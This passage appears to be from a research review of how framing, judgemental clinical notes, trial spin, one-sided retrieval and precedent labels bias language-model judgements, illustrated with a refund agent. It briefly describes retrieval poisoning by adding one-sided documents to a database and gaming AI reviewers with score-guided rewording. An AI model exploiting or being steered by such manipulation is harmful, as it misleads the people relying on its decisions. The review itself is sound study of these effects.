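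When the models also received the article, the bias in their severity ratings fell by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. Some of that fall may come from the article restoring facts that the headline left out, such as an exact number replaced by a rough one. Even so, if an agent sorts search results by title, having it open the pages should remove much of the distortion. In the 63,926 headlines that Zhou and Zhang collected, strongly framed ones made up 7% to 17% of each outlet's output, and 25% of health news.

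In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of slant: questions that presuppose an answer. In one case, a customer wants to sue a chain whose local branch has closed, and the model has to classify the legal problem. The right category is "courts", but a slanted question might suggest "consumer" instead. Nine fairly small open models scored 55% to 62% on neutral multiple-choice questions. They scored 70% to 90% on average when the slant favoured the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one.

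Slanted wording lowered accuracy most when it was in the question itself. When the question was neutral and only a supporting premise pointed towards the wrong answer, accuracy was 67% to 85%. That is higher than for neutral questions with no premise, so the premises can't have been very misleading. Slant in a retrieved document is more like a slanted premise than a slanted question, so the headline scores probably overstate the danger from documents.

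### What this means for an agent

In nearly all of these tests, the model gives only one answer. It can't look up anything beyond what the experimenter provides, and its choice has no consequences. The tests show that the judgements an agent acts on can depend on which of two equivalent figures a source quotes, but they don't show how often this would change what an agent does.

That depends partly on what the agent does when it is unsure. The refund agent passes doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a fraud check on the kettle order reports either that 90% of similar requests are genuine or that 10% are fraudulent. If the agent behaved like the models in Zhang and colleagues' study, the second wording would turn some referrals into refusals. Those customers would lose their human review, but a tester who counted only reversals between "pay" and "refuse" would report almost no effect.

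Wording can also change a model's probabilities without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option along with its choice. In one version of the task, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs, whichever wording was used, but loss wording lowered the probability it gave the risky option by about 11 points. This shift would not affect a developer who used only the choice, but it could change decisions near the cut-off for one who approved cases above a fixed probability.

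The few results that involve something like action show smaller effects. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had language-model agents bid in auctions, and describing the payoffs as gains or losses had no consistent benefit. Loss wording made the agents underbid somewhat more, and gain wording had a small effect that varied between models.

Kim and colleagues also ran 162 simulated household tasks in which GPT-4.1 mini planned a robot's actions. On average, the robot completed 55% of the task when the instruction leaned towards the right plan and 52% when it leaned towards a wrong one, and it had to replan slightly more often in the second case. The gap was wider for tasks with spatial constraints (66% against 59%), and there was no gap for tasks without constraints. The slant was in the user's instruction, which an agent is supposed to follow, so even this test does not show how much a slanted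 document would change what an agent does.

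## Judgemental and favourable wording in records and reports

Clinicians write hospital notes for each other, and the wording often shows what they think of the patient. A model that helps choose treatment has to rely on those notes. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models neutral and judgemental notes about the same patients and asked what to do next. Unlike in the household robot test, the slant was in the document and the request stayed the same.

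### Twenty-one phrases in a patient's notes

Clinical experts wrote one neutral note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then prepared 21 judgemental substitutions for each note. Seven cast doubt on what the patient reported, seven blamed the patient for missed treatment, and seven disparaged the patient's character. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

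Some notes contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 substitutions from the mixed pool, and others contained 1, 4 or 7 of a single type. With the neutral original, that made 15 versions of each note. Huang and colleagues produced each version for 128 patients who differed in name, age, gender and race. (In the sickle cell note, every patient was Black, and sexual orientation varied instead of race.) Each model therefore made 1,920 decisions per condition.

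The models chose from four options, with the least active scored 0, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most active 100. For the knee pain, these were to continue the current plan, order an MRI scan, refer the patient to a surgeon, or do both. The score measures how much treatment the model offers, and more treatment is not always better. For the sickle cell patient, the 100-point option is 4 mg of intravenous hydromorphone, a strong opioid, for a man who is asleep but easily woken. A lower score under judgemental wording shows that the wording changed the decision, but not which decision was better.

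All nine models offered less treatment when the notes were judgemental. Even a single judgemental phrase produced a statistically significant change, and the effect grew as phrases were added. Phrases expressing doubt reduced treatment somewhat more than those expressing blame or disparagement. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their decisions the most and GLM 5.0 the least. Some models' decisions changed little in some conditions.

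The 128 patients in each condition share one basic story, so the results are based on four stories, regardless of how many decisions the models made. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Fibromyalgia produced the largest changes, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because fibromyalgia has no objective test, so a model has little to use except the patient's account and the clinician's opinion of it. A careful human reader would also give the clinician's doubts more weight without such a test, so the large effect isn't necessarily a large error.

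Huang and colleagues also had the models complete a questionnaire about their attitudes to the patient, such as how likely they thought the patient was to exaggerate discomfort. Judgemental wording worsened every model's answers in every condition, even where treatment barely changed. The types of wording and the models also ranked differently on attitudes than on treatment. Blame affected attitudes most and doubt least, and Gemini 3 Flash's answers worsened most. A questionnaire about a model's attitudes is therefore a poor substitute for testing its decisions.

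### Phrases that change the facts

Huang and colleagues say their substitutions change only the subjective framing. The notes show that this is true of only some phrases.

| Type | Neutral note | Judgemental note | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | Very nearly |
| Doubt | "has remained abstinent from alcohol" | "claims to have remained abstinent from alcohol" | Only the neutral writer vouches for it |
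| Doubt | "limited by discomfort" (a test of how far the knee moves) | "Poor effort" | No: the cause is different |
| Blame | "declined a referral" | "refused a referral" | Yes |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | No: more often, and he runs out |
| Disparagement | a body mass index of 40 | the same figure, plus "morbidly obese" | Yes: 40 is the usual threshold for the term |
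| Disparagement | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" | "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | No: a count disappears and a dependence appears |

Other substitutions also change the facts. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient missed one refill of his medication because he had trouble getting to an appointment after moving home. In the judgemental note, he "has been poorly compliant" with it. The fibromyalgia patient hopes that a drug will enable him to exercise in the neutral note, but refuses to exercise unless he gets the drug in the judgemental one. A doctor might reasonably treat the patients described in the two versions of each note differently.

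Some answer options also echo the judgemental notes. For cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, the 0-point choice is to reinforce the importance of adherence and do nothing more, which is an obvious response to a patient the note calls "noncompliant".

Changed facts are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. Doubt reduced treatment more than blame or disparagement did, and most of the doubt phrases are words like "claims", "insists" and "reportedly", which leave the medical content almost intact but make the writer sound less sure of it. *Beyond Words*, a paper on teaching medical students to write notes, contrasts a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording turns the pain from a fact into a subjective and even suspicious account.

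A model that offers less treatment after reading "claims" may therefore be relying on the earlier clinician's opinion, although none of these notes gives a reason for the doubt. Repeating the experiment with only pairs like "declined" and "refused" would give a better estimate of the framing effect.

### Physicians who read the same kind of note

Physicians in training respond to such notes in the same direction as the models. In an experiment published in 2018, 413 medical students and residents at an urban teaching hospital each read one of two notes about a man with sickle cell disease, one of which was judgemental. The researchers assembled the judgemental note from phrases in the hospital's records. Much of its text, including the line about pain that is "still a 10", reappears in the sickle cell note that Huang and colleagues gave to the models.

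Readers of the judgemental note had more negative attitudes to the patient, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose the pain treatment, and those who read the judgemental note treated him less aggressively, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for those who read the neutral note. The two notes differed in about 20 places, including some changes of fact, so the result is comparable to the models' results with all 21 phrases, not with one.

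Many of the trainees noticed the slant. Only 45% of those who read the judgemental note thought its writer had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88% of those who read the neutral one. When asked what had given this impression, readers who had sensed a negative attitude picked out almost all of the differences between the notes. Noticing the wording evidently didn't stop it from influencing the group's decisions.

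### Wording compared with race, age and gender

Hospitals often test a model for bias by changing the patient's race or gender and checking whether its advice changes. Huang and colleagues made the same comparison across 128 patient variants and found that judgemental wording affected both treatment and attitudes far more than any demographic detail did.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets a change of name or race against changes to as many as 21 phrases, some of which alter the facts. It therefore doesn't show that one verb matters more than a patient's race.

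*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* reports that stigmatising terms about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain appeared in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients than in those about white patients. Beach and colleagues found the same pattern for words that express doubt. A model could therefore pass the usual test, giving identical advice when a tester changes only the patient's race, and still offer Black patients less treatment in practice because of the wording of their notes.

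The same figures suggest that notes with 14 or 21 such phrases are unusual. For most patients, the result for a single phrase is the relevant one.

### Spin in reports of cancer trials

Favourable wording in medical research is called spin when it makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether spin influences language models. They used 30 pairs of abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had prepared for a 2014 experiment on cancer specialists. All the abstracts described trials in which the new treatment had shown no statistically significant benefit on its main outcomes. One abstract in each pair had spin, and the other was edited to remove it while keeping the length within 25 words of the original. Both called the treatments "A" and "B" so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about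 a drug.

Twenty-two models rated each abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, including whether treatment A would benefit patients. For each model, Yun and colleagues fitted the equation

rating = β₀ + β₁ × spin

where "spin" is 1 for an abstract with spin and 0 for one without. With a single yes-or-no predictor, β₁ is simply the difference between the two average ratings. For the benefit question it was 0.71 among the human experts, and every one of the 22 models exceeded that. The models' average difference was 3.38 points.

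The experts may have been partly wary of the spin. They rated the treatments in the spun abstracts as more beneficial, but rated the trials as less rigorous and less important.

The models could often recognise spin when asked to look for it. They averaged 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even the models with accuracy above 80% were more influenced by spin than the experts were. As with the trainee physicians, being able to spot slanted wording did little to protect the models from it, although asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment reduced the effect.

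### What the neutral abstracts add

The pair of abstracts that Yun and colleagues print in full compares two drugs for advanced breast cancer. Both abstracts report the same main result, a hazard ratio of 0.92 for cancer progression (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The spun abstract calls treatment A "as effective as" B, while the neutral one calls it "not more effective". Neither phrase quite fits, because the interval is compatible with A being somewhat better or somewhat worse.

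The abstracts also report different results. The neutral version adds that 35.4% of patients on treatment A had died, compared with 33.5% on B, and that the two groups did not differ significantly in the time until treatment failed. It omits the share of patients whose cancer shrank or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks, which favours A (42.2% against 36.1%). These differences give readers of the neutral abstract some reason to rate A lower.

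Another pair of passages concerns an aid to detecting precancerous changes in the cervix. The passage with spin gives a favourable result for women whose earlier tests were only mildly abnormal, while the neutral passage gives the overall result, which was not significant. GPT-4o mini rated the benefit 7 out of 10 with the first and 3 with the second, but the passages differed in their numbers as well as their wording.

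Choosing which results to report is a recognised part of spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counts switching a trial's outcomes as a type of spin. The figure of 3.38 points therefore measures the combined effect of selection and wording, and overestimates the effect of framing alone.

The benefit question is ambiguous. A drug that works as well as the existing one could help patients who can't take the existing one, so a high rating isn't clearly a mistake. This ambiguity matters less when comparing models with experts, because both answered the same question about the same pairs. The models responded more strongly than the experts, but without a correct answer to compare with, it is hard to say how much of the difference was error.

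In a second test, Yun and colleagues collected 150 real abstracts with spin from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write a neutral version of each. The facts in the two versions probably match more closely than in the first test. The average difference in the benefit ratings fell to 1.99 points. Yun and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the use of a model for the editing, which was perhaps less thorough than a person would have been. The difference may also have fallen because GPT-4o worked only from the abstract, and so had no further trial results to add.

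### Confident and hedged research papers

The models in the spin study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected, once in a confident style and once in a hedged style. Six models then reviewed every version and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

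For comparison, they had each paper rewritten with linguistic features typical of native and of non-native English writers, without adding errors. The table shows the effect on acceptances. The framing effect is the first column of figures minus the second, and the flip rate is their sum.

| Model | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged | Framing effect (points) | Flip rate | Flip rate, native against non-native style |
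|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 2.8% | 18.2 | 23.8% | 16.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 19.6% | 7.9% | 11.7 | 27.5% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.1% | 5.0 | 25.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% | 4.6 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All six models gave higher scores to the confident versions on average. How often a model changed its decision would be misleading on its own. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its decision on about a quarter of the papers, but it did so almost as often when the rewriting concerned native and non-native style, which had almost no net effect. Its scores for the same paper also varied a great deal between repeated reviews, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points compared with about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of Gemini's changes are probably ordinary variation. Claude's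 changes were mostly in one direction, which random variation would not produce.

Gemma 3 preferred the confident version more strongly than Gemini did, scoring it higher for 52% of papers and the hedged version higher for 9%. But hardly any decisions changed, because it scored almost every paper well above the 4.5 cut-off. As with Jev's probabilities, the shift would change decisions only near the cut-off.

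Hedging seems to affect scores more than boasting. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. The hedged versions also differed much more from the originals in style, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested. Removing words that express certainty had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude.

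Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that the rewrites preserved the content, mostly with automatic measures of similarity, and the scores were high. But some hedges change a claim. In an example based on their own introduction, a method that rewrites papers "while preserving" their content becomes one that does so "while seeking to preserve" it. The second wording leaves open whether the method succeeded, which should matter to a reviewer.

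In an ordinary paper, a hedge can also reflect a weakness the researchers know about. Here a model inserted the hedges regardless of the paper's merits, but the reviewing models had no information showing this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current models respond to an author's confidence, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so when authors chose the hedges themselves.

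These models read whole papers, so style had an effect even when they could see the detailed methods and results. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes two other studies with similar results. In one, which covered more than 500 preprints, researchers revised only the presentation of the abstract, contribution statement and discussion, and AI review scores rose although the methods and results were unchanged. In the other, researchers raised the scores of full papers by rewording only the abstract, but they used the models' own scores to guide the rewording, which is closer to an attack than to ordinary framing.

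### What a summary passes on or adds

An agent may work from another model's summary of a long file. The refund agent, for instance, might receive one paragraph about a customer instead of five years of notes. Both the original writers and the summarising model influence its wording.

Yun and colleagues tested whether spin in an abstract still affects ratings after a model rewrites the abstract in plain language. They had 22 models summarise each abstract so that a ten-year-old could follow it, and three of those models then rated the treatment's benefit from the summary alone. Ratings were still higher when the original abstract had spin, by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater, 3.59 with GPT-4o mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The gap depended more on which model rated the benefit than on which wrote the summary.

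With the 150 additional abstracts, the gaps were 0.80, 1.69 and 1.70 points. Because the originals in the first set differed in content, some of the larger gaps will reflect different results that the summaries repeated accurately. No people rated the summaries, and it is unclear whether the models amplified the spin or preserved it.

Summaries can also change the tone of a text that was not slanted. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. GPT-4o mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

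That percentage is an average over four old and mostly small models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 Mini. Individual models ranged from 14.5% to 34.5%. Mistakes by the labelling model also count as changes, and so do summaries that alter the tone by leaving out a complaint.

Summaries turned praise into criticism, or the reverse, in under 1% of the interviews and at most 4% of the reviews. Almost all the changes were to or from neutral, and many made the text blander. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3 Mini. In the interviews, 9% to 13% went from negative to neutral, but another 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. A summarising step can therefore remove slant from some documents and add it to others.

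A summary can also change how prominent each part of a text is. Alessa and colleagues found that about 6% of summaries were noticeably closer in content to the opening third of the text than to the middle third. This may be harmless in a news interview that opens with its main point, but if a refund file opens with an old dispute, the summary might give that dispute more space than the current claim about a broken kettle.

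In hospitals, "ambient" AI tools now listen to some consultations and draft the notes, which clinicians then edit. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched 66,297 sections of such notes for 251 terms that earlier researchers had classed as stigmatising. They found at least one in 21.4% of the AI drafts and 24.0% of the edited versions.

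Both figures are too high as measures of judgemental wording. "Control" and "believes" make up just over half of the matches in the drafts, and "control" can be neutral, as when a doctor writes that a patient's blood pressure is under control. Zhou and colleagues also had no recordings of the consultations to compare with the drafts, so they couldn't tell whether a tool had introduced a term or repeated one used in the consultation. Models can produce such language themselves. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* reports it in more than 35% of their answers about conditions related to alcohol and substance use.

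When clinicians edited the AI drafts, they added "apparently" 853 times, "states" 1,176 times and, less often, "refused", "adamant" and "poor historian". "States" is often a neutral way to attribute a remark, but several of these words can express doubt about a patient's account. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, wording that expressed doubt reduced treatment more than any other type. Having clinicians check every AI draft may catch factual errors, but a hospital can't assume that it will make the wording more neutral for the next reader, whether that is a doctor or an agent.

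## One-sided sources and recorded past decisions

An agent usually reads several documents returned by a search before it acts. Each document can be accurate and neutrally worded while the set favours one answer. Suppose the refund agent searches the shop's records for kettles that stopped heating, and the search returns three refusals and none of the refunds. Together, these accurate records give a misleading picture of how the shop treats such customers.

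Two sets of documents like these contain different facts, so a model may be right to respond to the difference. It is harder to judge whether the model gives the documents the right amount of weight.

### Which documents a search returns

Search software mostly ranks documents by how well they match a query, and this ranking does nothing to balance the sides of a dispute. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) cites two benchmarks that measured the effect. One found that search tools favour documents that support a claim, at about 58.5%. The other found that search results covered every perspective in only 40% of cases.

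Asking the software for varied results may not help, because the usual methods avoid returning two documents with similar wording, and articles on opposite sides of a question often use much the same words.

### Arguments for one side

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested how documents affect a model's answers once the model has received them. They used 107 disputed issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website, along with about 1,000 human-written arguments for and against. The issues ranged from gun control to whether golf is a sport. They worded each question in six neutral ways so that slanted wording could not explain the answers. The model saw no arguments, arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both, and it answered each prompt 15 times. They tested five models on all the issues and four more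 on only the ten issues where the first five disagreed most.

All nine models tended to move towards the side with more arguments. With no arguments to read, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal in every run when all the arguments were for it, and opposed removal in 97.2% of runs when all the arguments were against it. When the arguments were three to one for removal, it favoured removal in 93.3% of runs. When they were three to one against, it opposed removal in 59.4%.

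A single dissenting argument sometimes outweighed the rest. When all the arguments about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, were negative, Llama 3.1 405B took a negative view of the law in every run. When one of the arguments was positive, it did so in 6.7% of runs. For eight of the nine models, a single contrary argument moved answers on at least one issue by more than 50 percentage points.

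Other opinions barely changed. In 39% of the combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it read anything, and every model tested on the full set had issues on which one-sided arguments changed nothing. A few opinions shifted in the opposite direction to the arguments. For example, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one.

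Triedman and Shmatikov also score each model's open-mindedness from 0 to 100, and the five models tested on everything scored between 5 and 7. These low scores are easy to misread because the formula counts a change only if the model's most common answer flips, and it gives the most weight to balanced arguments, which offer little reason to flip. Under the published formula, a model that began certain of its view and then always sided with the majority of the arguments would score only 33.

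The result on refusals may matter more for agents. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of runs when the prompt contained no arguments. It never declined when the prompt contained arguments, even equal numbers on each side. If an agent that passes doubtful cases to a person behaved the same way, retrieving a few articles could stop it from asking for help, regardless of their content.

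Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. Their experiment shows that the kind of arguments found in such sources can sway one. They varied how many arguments they gave the model and which side those arguments took, but didn't compare the same argument from a respected source and an obscure one, so the experiment can't show how much authority adds. The models they tested are also at least a year and a half old.

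### An accurate but lopsided database

An October 2026 experiment added the search step and used newer models. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) started with a database of about 52,000 documents and 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. They then added 588 documents that argued for one side of each topic. Two people checked 252 of these and, after resolving disagreements, judged that all 252 made verifiable claims, had sources to support them, and took a clear side.

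For each question, the software retrieved five documents and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a short answer from them. Another model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table gives the average scores.

| Documents added per topic | Average share of the topic's documents | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
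|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With seven documents added, the two databases produced scores about 0.70 apart, equivalent to switching 35 of every 100 answers from opposing to supporting. Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta, shifted in the same directions. The weakest result was for Google's Gemma 4 with opposing documents, which scored −0.095, barely distinguishable from zero.

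The model's reading could be more one-sided than the shares in the table suggest, because the shares cover all the documents available on a topic and the model reads only five. If the seven added documents match the question better than the roughly 30 already there, they can take all five places. The prompt also required the model to answer using only the retrieved documents and not to refuse because the evidence was limited. A model that followed these instructions would lean the same way as the five documents, so much of the shift comes from the search and the instructions. Replacing the top five results with a balanced five removed most of the shift.

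Yang and colleagues describe the additions as an attack, but a database can also become one-sided without an attacker. For example, support staff may write long notes about customers they distrust and nothing about the rest. The usual quality checks would miss the problem in either case, because they measure whether an answer is faithful to its sources, and an accurate summary of five one-sided articles would pass.

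### An older finding about style

Search results often conflict, and a model then has to decide which document to believe. For an early experiment on this, reported in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. In each trial, a model saw one paragraph that answered yes and one that answered no. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its trials in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

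Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs. The control edit added only "Thanks for reading!" Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either left the win rate unchanged or reduced it. The win rate rose substantially when the paragraph opened with a sentence saying it was about the question. They concluded that models relied heavily on a text's relevance and largely ignored its style.

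That conclusion now looks too broad. It was based on LLaMA-2, two other models of its generation, GPT-4 and an early Claude, and even among these, GPT-4 did not show the link between relevance and win rate. In the later experiments on patients' notes, cancer trials and research papers, wording changed models' judgements considerably. But those models judged one document at a time, and style may matter less when two documents contradict each other. Repeating Wan and colleagues' contests with current models would show whether the models or the task explains the difference.

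We also can't tell from their result whether a source's name matters, because they left out web addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the information in the text.

### Who is named as the source

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories or research papers with the same content but different sources. The larger models in particular consistently chose some sources over others. Another test used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that sets articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which ones the models picked. They picked an article with a right-leaning perspective more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

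Some of these preferences are sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and in 19% when they were about computer vision. A journal's name is evidence about a medical paper's quality, and a reader who can't check the methods should use it.

Other preferences can't be defended this way. Models often treated a news outlet differently depending on whether it was described by its age or by the year it was founded. The two descriptions give the same information, like "90% survive" and "10% die", so the difference is a true framing effect.

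*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented sources so that models could not rely on real reputations. Thirteen open models were given two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, with a named source for each. Most of the models gave the most weight to government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, which is a reasonable order if nothing else is known.

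The order reversed when a social media user's table appeared twice. Repeating it under the same username moved the models' probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points, even though the copy added no evidence. Attributing the two copies to different users moved them by 34 points, but putting both users' names above a single copy moved them by only 6. The models evidently responded far more to repeated text than to the number of people who vouched for it.

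If support software copies one worker's doubtful remark into three tickets, the refund agent may treat it as three pieces of evidence. Schuster and colleagues required models to give a multiple-choice answer immediately, but a model that reasons first might notice the repetition.

A source's name can also change what a model evaluates. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, while the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model.

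When no author was named, each model's average agreement with the statements was above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by 6.18% across all topics and 24.43% on international relations. On international relations, agreement fell by 14.22% for Grok 2 and 2.64% for o3-mini, while Mistral's 4.51% fall was not statistically significant.

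DeepSeek Reasoner gave a rating of 85% to a statement that Taiwan is a sovereign state when the author was "a person", and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal public healthcare from "a person", and 0% to the same statement from "a person from the USA".

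Germani and Spitale argue that the models are taking a shortcut rather than showing hostility to a nationality. The models infer what someone from that country would be expected to believe, they argue, and rate the statement lower because it departs from that. This could help to spot a forged quotation, but it is a mistake when the task is to judge the statement itself. The examples are extreme cases, and the average effects on most topics were much smaller.

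### Three past refunds

A record of a past decision describes both what happened in a case and what somebody decided about it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, separated these two parts in an experiment that closely resembles this report's running example of a refund desk.

One of their cases concerns Steam, the online games shop. The policy, which they paraphrased from the real one, promises a refund if the customer requests it within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours. Staff review other requests, with no guarantee of a refund. The policy excludes in-game purchases in other companies' games, and a player banned for cheating loses the right to a refund for that game.

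A customer bought a cooperative survival game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. An update has since removed the online co-op mode that the shop advertised. The customer has played an hour too long to qualify for an automatic refund, so the refund request depends on discretion.

A lookup tool then returns three past cases, which are near-copies of this one with a few details changed. One customer wants a refund for in-game currency, one has a cheating ban, and one bought the game 200 days ago and has played for 120 hours. The researcher who wrote the cases judged that the rules called for refusing all three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided the new request six times in each condition:

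| Past cases shown | Refunds approved |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 |
| Three, each recorded as DENY | 0 of 6 |
| The same three, each recorded as APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| The same three, with no decision recorded | 0 of 6 |

Changing three words in the records switched the model from always refusing the refund to always approving it. The reason it gave for one approval mentioned "similar past cases".

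### Records and facts push in opposite directions

The full experiment covered 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and the US tax authority. Each request had two sets of three near-copies, one with facts that favoured approval under the rules and one with facts that favoured refusal. DeepSeek received each set with all three cases recorded as APPROVE, with all three recorded as DENY, and with no decisions recorded. The table shows how often it approved the new request.

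| Facts of the past cases | All recorded as DENY | No decisions recorded | All recorded as APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour approval | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Favour refusal | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

Switching the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 38.5 points in the first row and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. But when no decisions were recorded, the model approved the new request 26.2 points less often if the past cases deserved approval on their facts than if they deserved refusal.

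In a well-kept database, the record matches the facts, so the relevant comparison is between approval rates of 44.1% and 28.7%, a difference of about 15 points. A tester who swapped whole cases would find only this difference and miss the two larger effects that partly cancel each other out. Both rates are below the 55.1% approval rate with no past cases, so correctly recorded precedents of either kind made the model stricter.

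GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on the public policies, with effects of +32.7 points for the records and −21.0 for the facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 received only labelled cases, under policies of invented organisations, and the records moved its approval rate by 30.9 points. Under the invented policies, turning reasoning on reduced the records' effect on DeepSeek from 55.1 points to 37.5. Part of that drop may have occurred because reasoning made the model stricter in general, which left less room for the records to lower approval.

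### Why good past cases might hurt a new one

Yao and colleagues suggest that the new request looks worse by comparison. Three hours of play may seem only slightly too long when a model reads the policy alone, but it stands out next to three customers who all played for less than two hours.

This contrast reading has two versions. The model may use the approvable cases to work out what the new request lacks, which is a sensible way to read precedents but can mislead if the model gives weight to differences that don't decide the outcome under the rules. Or strong past cases may lead the model to apply a higher standard, as a grader might give an average essay a lower mark after reading three excellent ones. The experiment doesn't show which version is right. A test would need approvable past cases that qualify under a rule that isn't relevant to the new request, so that the model couldn't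 use them to work out what the request lacks.

The effect could also be a correction, if the requests really did fall short and the good past cases helped the model detect this. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policies. They agreed that 19 should be approved and 20 refused, and said that the last one had too little information.

The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points for requests that people would approve and by 23.3 points for requests they would refuse. If the model were being corrected, approval should have fallen mainly in the second group. In the first group, past cases that deserved approval pushed the model away from the human answer. With only about 20 requests in each group, these estimates are rough, and the true effects could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. But the fall in the first group is clear enough to show that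 correction is not the whole explanation.

### How far the result extends

The effect of the records depended on how closely the past cases resembled the new one. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching those records moved approval by 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 for near-copies of the request itself in the same run. The effect of the facts shrank less, from −29.0 to −22.3 points. A real refund database may contain few near-copies of a new request, in which case the 9.0-point figure is probably the better guide. A shop that receives hundreds of complaints about the same faulty kettle model is closer to the original experiment.

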